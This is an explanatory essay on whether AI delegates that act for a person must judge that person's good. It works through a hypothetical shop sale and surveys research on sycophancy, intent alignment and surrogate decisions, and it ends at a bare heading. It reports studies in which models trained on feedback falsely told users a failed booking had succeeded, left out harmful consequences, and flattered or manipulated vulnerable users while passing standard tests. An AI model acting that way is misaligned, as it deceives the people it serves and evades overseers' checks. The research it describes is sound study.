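# Whether AI delegates that serve people's interests must judge human values

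## What is the objection?

An AI delegate is an AI system that acts on behalf of a particular person or group, its principal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the general type as an assistant that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, and asks questions when the user's aims are unclear. Delegates already make small trades. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees a delegate each, and the delegates closed 186 real sales among themselves without checking back with the employees.

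One attraction of building AI to do what people want is that nobody has to put a theory of the human good into a machine. But a delegate that tries to do what its principal wants can end up seeking her approval. The natural correction is to tell it to serve her interests, meaning what is actually good for her, which seems to require such a theory after all. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the right aims, disagree about whether it does.

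Delegates are appealing partly because they offer cheap expertise. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that an AI agent could help an ordinary buyer bargain over a house, or represent residents in local government proceedings that they have no time to attend. The larger reason to use delegates is that everyone else will have AI systems too. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world of 10 billion humans and 100 billion human-level AI systems, where change comes too fast for people to follow. In his view, such a world goes well only if some AI systems look out for human interests, and people who would rather not delegate to AI will have no comparably efficient alternative. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that personal representatives would help at the margin, but that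 companies and states would run stronger ones and individuals could still lose influence.

### Nadia's sale

Suppose that Nadia owns half of a shop and has a delegate to sell it for her. Two offers come in. Offer A is $200,000 now. Offer B is $1,500 a month for 20 years. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the 240 payments of offer B are worth

1,500 × (1 − (1 + r)^−240) / r, with r = 0.05/12,

or about $227,000 today. Nadia would rate A 9 out of 10 and B 6. All she has said to the delegate is "get me the best deal".

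If the interest rate is above roughly 6.6% a year, B's monthly payments are worth less than $200,000 today, so A is worth more.

### Intent alignment and value alignment

Christiano told Filan that by intent alignment he means that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers the AI's aim but not its knowledge. If Nadia's delegate takes A because it wrongly believes that she wants cash quickly, it is still intent-aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted.

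Value alignment requires more. A value-aligned AI has its own goals, which match what is good, so people could trust it to act on them without correction. If Nadia foolishly orders a sale to A, an intent-aligned delegate has a reason to obey simply because she wants it, whereas a value-aligned one would sell to A only if that were good.

Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, distinguishes value alignment more sharply from personal intent alignment, which covers only the short-term wants of one or more particular people. In a comment on the LessWrong post *intent alignment seems incoherent*, Herd describes this as roughly following instructions as the person meant them. The narrower target attracts developers because they do not have to define what is good, and an AI that follows instructions can help them correct their first attempt. Intent alignment might also be a stage on the way to something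 better, as in the title of Herd's November 2024 post, *Intent alignment as a stepping-stone to value alignment*.

### What a delegate could follow

"What she wants" can mean several things. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six possible targets in 2020, and *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) lists them with their limits. AI researchers often confuse them, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

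| Target | The delegate does | What that means for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the principal tells it to do | "Get me the best deal", and nothing more |
| Intentions | what the principal meant | Whatever she had in mind by "best": the most money, or the soonest |
| Revealed preferences | what the principal's behaviour shows that she prefers | How she has chosen between money now and money later in the past |
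| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | Her choice once she understood B's present value and the risk that the buyer stops paying |
| Interests | what is best for her, objectively speaking | Whichever offer leaves her better off, whatever she thinks of it |
| Values | what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Also whether the sale treats the buyer and the co-owner fairly |

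The usual reason for climbing this ladder is that an AI can follow the lower rungs perfectly and still produce bad results. Instructions, intentions and preferences can each be "misinformed, irrational, or unethical", as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) puts it. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have learned to expect little may ask for little. In a harmless example from Project Deal, a delegate matched its principal's preference but missed his interest by buying him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found the delegate's model of his taste uncanny, but he had little need for a second snowboard.

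The trouble for delegates starts with informed preferences. To work out what Nadia would want if she were rational and informed, somebody has to filter the preferences she shows, and Shen and colleagues observe that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. Her interests are even further removed from anything she says or does.

On their account, Gabriel prefers the top rung, partly because a person can have an interest in something she has no right to, such as the proceeds of a theft. The conflict already matters to companies that build delegates. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Not everyone accepts Gabriel's ranking. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, think Gabriel dismissed idealised preferences too quickly.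 *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses a shorter ladder of instruction, intention, preference and value, with no rung for interests, so a delegate that has to look beyond Nadia's preferences can turn only to values.

Approval is missing from both ladders, although it is the easiest thing to measure. It is the principal's favourable reaction to what the delegate did or proposes, such as a rating, thanks or consent. An intention exists before the delegate acts and determines what would count as success, whereas approval comes afterwards and depends partly on the delegate's own choices. If by "best" Nadia meant the highest value at 5% interest, offer B carries out her intention and gets a rating of 6. A warmer description of B might raise the rating to 8 without making B fit her intention any better.

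A user's intention is easy to confuse with their approval because "intention" is a loose word. As *Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, it can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. A delegate that works from the last meaning is already close to guessing what will please the user. The paper recommends that researchers set the target before the AI acts, so that nobody can reconstruct it from the outcome. This also keeps approval from being mistaken for intention.

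### The five steps

1. An intent-aligned delegate need not know what is good for its principal. It only has to try to do what she wants.
2. In practice the delegate learns what she wants from her approval, and it can win her approval without serving her.
3. So its designers, or the principal herself, tell it to serve her interests.
4. Neither her orders nor her approval settle what her interests are, so the delegate must form its own view of them.
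5. Forming that view is the value-alignment problem again, which intent alignment was supposed to avoid.

In Nadia's sale, a delegate that has learned to earn high ratings takes offer A, which costs her about $27,000 at 5% interest. Somebody therefore tells the delegate to serve Nadia's interests instead of aiming for high ratings. It now needs another way to rank the offers, but Nadia asked only for the "best" one. Present value depends on an interest rate, and the right rate for Nadia depends on what she would do with $200,000 and how well she could live with relying on the buyer for 20 years. The delegate needs only to estimate which offer is better, but that is an estimate of what is good for Nadia, and she has given it nothing to check the estimate against.

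Step 1 follows from the definition of intent alignment. Step 2 is a claim about how people build these systems, and it has decent support. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they use proxies such as the approval of human overseers. Shen and colleagues describe how AI systems then find loopholes that satisfy the proxy in unintended ways. A familiar example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user without justification.

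Project Deal shows the gap between approval and interests more clearly, because the experimenters could measure both. They ran the same market four times. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting a delegate based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or on the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Yet on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, people rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these runs and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. This was a pilot with volunteers from Anthropic's own staff, and some of the 11 may have just liked their goods better. The delegates also weren't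 trying to get good ratings, since the survey came after the bargaining. But the experiment does support the second half of step 2, that a delegate can do worse for people without losing their approval. A developer who trained delegates on those fairness scores could not have told from them that Haiku was the weaker negotiator.

Step 3 already appears in policy proposals. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) calls for a duty of loyalty on companies that develop and deploy consumer AI agents, above all in areas such as finance and healthcare. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) notes that legal scholars are asking whether the agents themselves owe fiduciary duties, the kind a trustee owes a beneficiary. The Stanford brief addresses a different risk from the one in step 2, that companies will steer agents to favour the company over the user. Step 4 still applies to its remedy, because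 an agent that must put Nadia's best interests first needs some idea of what they are.

The argument in *intent alignment seems incoherent* is close to steps 4 and 5. Any instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so an AI must either settle the ambiguity by its own judgement or ask. The answer will be ambiguous too, so the AI must judge when to stop asking. It must also tell a passing wish from what people would endorse on reflection, and refuse requests that are against their best interests. An AI that does this thoroughly enough is working out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named extrapolated volition in 2004. If it stops short of that, the post argues, its aims and theirs must eventually diverge.

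The post is about very capable AI working for a company's developers, and its author admits to being confused about what defenders of intent alignment have in mind. In the comments, Herd agrees that long-term intent alignment is pretty much incoherent, because people have few long-term intentions, but argues that following an instruction as the person meant it is coherent enough. That reply works well for "sell to whoever offers cash first" but less well for "get me the best deal", a short instruction that leads the delegate to think about the next 20 years of Nadia's life.

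A delegate that does form its own view may fill the gap with something that isn't Nadia's. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an agent that tries to infer a user's "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto the user. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, saw something like this happen. They had language models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans in two ways. As a mirroring representative, which the study calls a "delegate", the model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how much each outcome would benefit the person in the short and long term, and voted for the higher total. The researchers concede that defining the trustee's job is "inherently normative".

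On contested policies, the trustee votes drifted towards what the model favoured when it had no voter to represent. With most of the weight on long-term interests, GPT-4o's agreement with its own default stance rose from 63% to 83%, and Claude Sonnet's from 57% to 72%. Average support for more immigration into the United States rose from 59% to 92%. Trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion where experts agree, for example on cutting carbon emissions, and Fulay and colleagues count that as a benefit. But the models' defaults already matched the experts on all of those issues, so the same drift would explain both results. Although the models are now old and the voters were fictional, with no real interests to compare the votes against, the instruction to serve people's long-term interests still moved the votes away from the voters' own and towards the model's.

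### Where the replies strike

Some replies are objections to step 3. Much of what is wrong with approval-seeking may be deceit, which a delegate can avoid without any idea of what is good for Nadia. The same reasoning would extend to a rule against manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. If the delegate can't win approval by deceit or manipulation, perhaps nobody has to tell it to serve Nadia's interests.

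Step 4 is the claim that the delegate needs a view of its own. One objection is that the delegate could instead follow Nadia's considered preference, which is what she would want if she were informed and had time to think. Another is that it could protect her options and resources and let her decide how to use them.

Other replies accept that the delegate has a view but deny that step 5 follows. A corrigible delegate keeps Nadia informed and able to correct, redirect or stop it, so its view can be wrong without doing lasting harm. If the delegate is uncertain enough about what is good for her, it may defer, leaving the decision to her even though it could act on its own estimate.

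Everyday delegation raises a further doubt about step 5. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people hand decisions to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and to doctors who give them less time than they would like. The paper's most demanding conditions, total trust in the agent's beliefs and near-perfect alignment of values, apply to a principal willing to hand over any decision, whereas Nadia has handed over one sale. A delegate could perhaps judge one sale well without having goals that anyone would trust for every decision. If so, step 5 needs more support than the five-step argument gives it.

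## Which failures of approval-seeking need a judgement of someone's good?

Nadia could come to approve of a bad sale in at least four ways. The delegate might misreport the offers. It might report them accurately but frighten her about one of them. She might approve on the day and regret the sale within a year. Or she might approve calmly, with all the facts, of a sale that still leaves her worse off. The five-step argument's correction for all four is to tell the delegate to serve her interests. Yet a developer can do a lot about misreporting, fear and hasty approval without deciding which offer is better for Nadia. The argument therefore has its full force only when her approval is calm and informed.

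### How training on ratings rewards approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model already trained on a large body of data, using ideal answers from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model replies to a prompt, reward signals score the replies, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

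People can't rate every reply, so developers usually train a second model to predict their ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes what developers want, such as correct answers, from the ratings that hurried people give and from the predicted ratings used in training. If people fall for confident rhetoric, the second model will predict high ratings for it, and the model being trained on those predictions will learn to produce it.

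*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that even a small bias among raters can grow in this process. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good replies and pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn such comparisons into scores, the probability of picking one reply over another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between their scores. A 55% preference therefore gives agreeing replies a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by roughly e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how hard the company trains. If 40% of the model's replies agreed with the user before training, the share rises to 45% at β = 1 and to 83% at β = 10.

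Light training changes the share of agreeing replies by about β × p(1 − p) × g, where p is the starting share and g is the average score of agreeing replies minus that of the rest. Agreement therefore grows whenever g is positive. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement just enough to stop it from growing, while changing the trained model as little as possible. To apply this penalty, a company has to recognise when a reply endorses the user's belief, but it doesn't have to judge what is good for the user.

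OpenAI ran into this problem in a product that 500 million people were using every week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it based on their reactions. The company began rolling the update back on 28 April.

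This was OpenAI's early assessment, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the thumbs data contributed. But the remedies it promised, steering the model away from sycophancy and strengthening its guardrails for honesty, did not require a theory of what is good for 500 million people.

Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that raw user ratings are the more dangerous signal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users by leaving them with false beliefs or value judgements that were not their own, or by leading them to act in ways that did not fit their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts ratings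 during training, on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. When the model picked the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering ones changed little. A carefully trained preference model therefore seems to remove most of the bias towards such replies without discouraging them.

### Approval won by false reports

Suppose Nadia's delegate tells her that an independent valuer put her half of the shop at $170,000. No valuer has looked at it, but the claim makes offer A look excellent, and her rating rises from 9 to 10. An auditor can catch this just by asking for the valuation, without judging what Nadia ought to want from life.

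Models can learn to make such reports. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the users could not see. The users tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

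Wen and colleagues reported a related effect with real people. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes each to check a model's answers about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes each to check its programs. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the model's work, although the work was correct barely more often. They also accepted more of its mistakes. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they judged correct rose from 41% to 65%.

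That evidence now looks weak. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, attributes much of the result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. The reviewers fixed the bugs in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They do not question that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

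In ordinary use, outright invention seems rare. Sharma and colleagues had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025, and found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. The most common way models distorted reality was to validate what the user already believed. Nadia's delegate is therefore less likely to invent a valuer than to agree with her when she says that $200,000 today is obviously worth more than $1,500 a month for 20 years. A present-value calculation can still expose that mistake.

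Praise is harder to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks they did something wrong and is told "You did what's right for you". On average, the 11 models studied endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. (The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.) Cheng and colleagues had to rely on the Reddit readers' moral verdict to show that this was too much agreement. Likewise, if Nadia's delegate told her that A was right for her, anyone checking that claim would need a view of her good. The delegate can avoid this difficulty by giving her the figures without praise.

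### Approval won by changing the person

The value of offer B depends on whether the buyer keeps paying. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that the payments stop for good. At 5% interest, B is then worth about $218,000, still more than A. The delegate reports all this correctly, but it keeps returning to the story of a seller who was ruined by a default. Nadia comes to dread B, lowers her rating of it from 6 to 2, and thanks the delegate for finding A. Everything the delegate told her was true, but it won her approval by changing how she felt about B.

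An observer can object to this without knowing which offer is better for Nadia. The story contained no information about this buyer, yet it changed how she judged the offers. A developer could forbid such methods, or could judge the delegate by the wishes Nadia had before it influenced her. People disagree about which methods of influence are legitimate, but they can debate that without deciding what Nadia should do with her money.

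Two of the settings in Williams and colleagues' experiment produced this sort of influence. When the booking tool failed, the model sometimes tried to dissuade the user from travelling, for instance by casting doubt on the weather in New York. In another setting, simulated users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better feedback later if they had gone ahead. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences. The researchers admit that this second setting is unrealistic. More worryingly, in simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it, even when they made up just 2% of the total, and it behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. A personal delegate would find such weaknesses more easily because it would know one person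 very well.

Flattery can change real people too. In Cheng and colleagues' most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers mostly to this last measure, which covers people's intentions rather than their habits.

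Some of the difference may also come from the comparison. Cheng and colleagues' non-sycophantic model disapproved of what the user had done, so the gap combines the effects of flattery and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral model for comparison instead. In one of its studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. Longer use did have a small effect on how satisfying people found real social contact. After three weeks of conversations every other day, people with the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with others. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from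 an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends, which would mean that flattery can change what people want as well as what they believe.

### Approval given too early

In this version of the sale, Nadia hears the truth about both offers, nobody frightens her, and she takes A and gives it a 9. Within a year she wishes she had the monthly income. The obvious correction is to ask her again after a year, and perhaps to train the delegate on her later answer. This doesn't require anyone else to judge what is good for her, because the later verdict is still hers.

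Sharma and colleagues found that some users regretted sending partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and users rated those conversations well below average. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048%, and users rated those conversations above average. Most of these users kept their false beliefs and expressed no regret. Asking again later can therefore catch decisions that people come to regret, but it works poorly on someone who is still deceived. Nadia's second verdict is only useful if the delegate's reports were honest.

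A longer wait also makes it harder to tell which of the model's actions led to the outcome. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this a credit-assignment problem in *Position*. By the time Nadia regrets the sale, she may have changed jobs or moved house. Training also tends to follow whatever signal is quick and plentiful.

Later approval can also be too generous. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, and the figure was above 60% even for high-stakes advice. Yet their well-being had improved no more than the control group's.

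People who had followed the advice said it made them feel better, rating it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. But the difference was just as large among those who had talked about hobbies. A developer who collected these later ratings would have concluded that the personal advice was working, when it helped people no more than talking about hobbies did. The researchers learned this from a control group and a well-being score they built from standard questionnaires on things like mood, anxiety and depression. Choosing those questionnaires was itself a modest judgement about what is good for people.

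The trial found that the advice did no measurable good, not that it did harm. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none, and one 20-minute session may be too little to change anybody's well-being. The result does suggest that Nadia's satisfaction a year later would be weak evidence that the sale was good for her. She might be pleased with A partly because she acted on the advice to take it.

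### Calm and informed approval

Now suppose Nadia knows that B is worth more at 5% interest and has an accurate idea of the risk that the buyer will stop paying. She thinks about it for a month and takes A, because she wants to put the whole $200,000 into her brother's restaurant. She expects the restaurant to fail. It does, and ten years later she says she would do the same again.

In this case the delegate's reports to Nadia were true, nobody manipulated her feelings, and asking her again would not change her answer. Anyone who still thinks the delegate should have steered her towards B must rely on a judgement about her good that she does not share. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument apply here without the qualifications that weaken them elsewhere.

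Of the failures of approval-seeking, Nadia's case most clearly needs a theory of the good, but whether it is a failure at all depends on which theory is right. If her interests are whatever she would want once she was informed and had thought it over, then A served them, and calm, informed approval can never go against a person's interests. On Gabriel's ladder, interests are what is objectively best for her, so a considered choice can go against them.

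Direct evidence is scarce, partly because researchers would need such a theory to recognise a case. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic model received 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging model often praised its objective advice. But the models were unlabelled, and participants were not told that weeks of flattery might make their friends seem less satisfying. A better test would give them that information and some time to think, then offer the choice again. If most still chose the sycophantic model, it would be hard to call their approval hasty or uninformed.

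Sharma and colleagues likewise leave open the possibility that the high ratings for disempowering conversations reflect a robust human desire to defer. By their definition, a person who defers knowingly and in line with her own values is not disempowered, and neither is Nadia when she backs the restaurant. They chose this definition because they think people have to discover their values for themselves. Their study therefore shows how much of the trouble with approval-seeking can be measured without a theory of the good. Anderson and colleagues go further and call for an optional mode that aims at a user's long-term well-being. Their models for it include a parent who refuses a child's requests for candy, and that refusal requires the kind of judgement the objection is about.

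### Does choosing the facts already need a view of her good?

Requiring a delegate to report honestly would correct only some failures of approval-seeking, because the delegate cannot report everything and can mislead by what it leaves out. It could truthfully tell Nadia only about B's risks and A's convenience, and she would choose A as surely as if it had lied. Williams and colleagues' model influenced people this way when it left out harmful consequences. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict. They also found that people often took even "neutral" replies as approval, so a delegate cannot avoid influencing Nadia by saying little.

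In a case like Nadia's, her own aim largely determines which facts the delegate should report. She asked for the best deal, and if she means the most money, the report should include any fact that could reverse the order of the offers. The risk of default is one such fact. At 5% interest, B is worth less than $200,000 if the chance that the buyer stops paying for good is more than about 1.6% a year. From arithmetic alone, the delegate can tell that Nadia needs to hear about this risk, and roughly how precisely to estimate it.

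Other facts matter only if she cares about them. For example, the buyer behind offer A may plan to demolish the shop, which her mother founded. To decide whether to mention this, the delegate must either predict whether it would change Nadia's choice or ask her what she wants to know about the buyers. Either way, it needs to know what she cares about, but it doesn't have to judge whether she is right to care.

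This test is too generous because the story of the ruined seller would also change Nadia's choice, so the delegate still needs a rule about which methods of influence are acceptable. The test is also too strict, because some facts may bear on her good even though they would not change her choice. If she ignores a warning that she is saving too little for old age, the delegate has to decide whether to repeat it, and her preferences don't settle that. A delegate with room for only five facts has to make many such decisions.

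The problem is smallest when a person has a definite aim, as with most sales, and largest when she wants help working out what to do with her life. Sharma and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, against less than 1% of those about software. They also make an exception to their own approach when a user is in acute crisis, putting immediate safety ahead of the user's empowerment. A delegate that follows this advice has to judge what is good for the person, because it must decide what she most needs to hear, whatever she has asked for.

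## What must a delegate judge to serve someone's interests?

According to step 4, a delegate that has to serve Nadia's interests must form its own view of what they are. How hard that is depends on what interests are and on how much of that view the delegate can get from Nadia. The claim in step 5, that forming such a view is the same problem as building an AI with good goals of its own, is much stronger and easier to dispute.

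### What Nadia's interests could be

For more than 2,000 years, philosophers have argued about what makes a life go well. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sorts their answers into four families. Hedonic theories equate well-being with pleasure, satisfaction and the absence of suffering. A delegate that accepted such a theory would have to predict how Nadia would feel. Twenty years of waiting for the buyer's monthly payment might make her anxious, and losing $200,000 in her brother's restaurant might make her miserable.

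Conative theories equate well-being with getting what one wants. The relevant wants include those one would have with better information and those about one's own wants, such as Nadia's wish to worry less about money. Under these theories, the delegate would have to find out what she wants and how strongly. If she wants to back her brother more than she wants the extra money, offer A is better for her.

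According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The usual candidates include close relationships, autonomy, accomplishment and understanding. The delegate would need to know what is on the list and how to weigh, say, Nadia's bond with her brother against her financial independence in old age. The same difficulty arises with perfectionist theories, which define a good life as one spent exercising human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom.

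A delegate can learn how Nadia is likely to feel and what she wants by studying her, but not what belongs on an objective list or which theory of well-being is true. Step 4 is therefore hardest for a delegate if some goods are objective.

In most sales the delegate can avoid the question because the theories agree. If Nadia had no plans for the money and the buyer were reliable, an extra $27,000 would make her more comfortable, help her get what she wants and leave her more to share with the people she loves. Backing the restaurant, by contrast, would leave her poorer and perhaps unhappier, but it is what she wants and may bring her closer to her brother. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer to combine the theories, because virtues help people reach their goals, and reaching goals brings satisfaction and happiness. But when these parts of a good life conflict, as they do over the restaurant, somebody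 has to decide how much each one counts.

### How well people judge for each other

When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors have long turned to a surrogate, usually a close relative. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out the standards that surrogates should follow, in order of priority. If the patient left instructions, the surrogate follows them. If not, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, deciding as the patient would have, based on the patient's values and past choices. Only if nobody knows anything about the patient's values does the surrogate use the best interests standard, choosing what would benefit the patient most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer.

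Medical ethics therefore treats a direct judgement of someone's good as the last resort. It prefers substituted judgement out of respect for the patient's autonomy, so a surrogate can use substituted judgement without believing that the patient would have chosen well. Considering the patient's best interests may also do little to identify the right option. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no option is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

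Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which surrogates tried to guess which treatments patients said they would want in imagined illnesses. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference. Later work found similar accuracy. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median across studies was 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%, though in at least two of those studies surrogates did better after hearing the patient's views. In *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over correctly predicted an average of 1.9 out of 3 of their partners' treatment preferences, yet more than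 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

Even these figures overstate how much surrogates know about the particular patient, because most patients want similar things. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a crude rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

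In a study of imagined strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of patients' decisions about a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the 200 surrogates predicted a yes, so their answers would have matched about 95.1% of the time by chance. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore only (96 − 95.1)/(100 − 95.1), or about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. In another scenario, kappa was slightly below zero.

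When surrogates don't know what someone wants, they tend to rely on what they would want themselves. *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a survey in which 1,466 people advised the spouse of an incapacitated 85-year-old. For a physically impaired patient who had left no instructions, 92% of those who would want life-extending care for themselves recommended it, compared with 49% of those who would prefer comfort care. Some respondents also went against instructions the patient had left. 23% did not recommend comfort care when a physically impaired patient had asked for it, and 32% did not recommend life-extending care when a patient with dementia had asked for it.

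Many surrogates do not try to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly educated white American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

Nadia's delegate has a great advantage over these surrogates because it can ask her what she wants. Funer and Hempeler criticize a proposal to train language models on patients' emails, social media posts and medical records so that doctors can use the models to predict what the patients would want. They think a person's own answer would matter even if a machine could predict it almost perfectly, because a deliberate choice is an act of self-determination, whereas a prediction is only evidence about what someone would choose. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani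 (2026) adds that if the emails reveal the patient's wishes, people can simply read them, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. Nadia's delegate runs the same risk if it guesses her wishes from her inbox.

Asking Nadia what she wants removes much of step 4. She can say that she wants the money for a restaurant, or that she hates depending on strangers. But she may not know how she would feel after ten years of depending on the buyer, and she hired a delegate partly to avoid answering questions all day. So the delegate still has to form a view about whatever she leaves open.

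### Knowing Nadia's values without sharing them

Even if the delegate needs such a view, step 5 may not follow. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. An atheist can correctly predict that her devout father would refuse a treatment on religious grounds. She needs true beliefs about her father to do this, but she doesn't have to share his faith.

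In the same way, a delegate could know that Nadia cares more about her brother than about her savings without itself caring about either. That is a belief about one person. The delegate's designers or the law can supply the moral claim that Nadia's priorities should decide the matter. That claim can rest simply on the shop being hers, without a theory of what is good for her, let alone for humanity.

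Value alignment requires far more, because a value-aligned AI needs good goals of its own. Knowing someone's values does not give an AI any goals, good or bad, and a swindler may know exactly what his victim loves. The delegate differs from the swindler because it is trying to do what Nadia wants. This is intent alignment, which the delegate already has under step 1. On this reply, the delegate needs intent alignment plus a good understanding of Nadia, and it is a mistake in step 5 to treat that understanding as a second set of goals.

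The reply is convincing if Nadia's interests depend on what she wants. It works fairly well for hedonic theories too, since how she will feel is also a fact about her. It fails for objective list theories, because the delegate could know everything about Nadia and still not know whether accomplishment is good for people who don't care about it. The reply also assumes that what someone wants is an ordinary fact, which a delegate could discover by watching them long enough.

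### Telling wishes from mistakes

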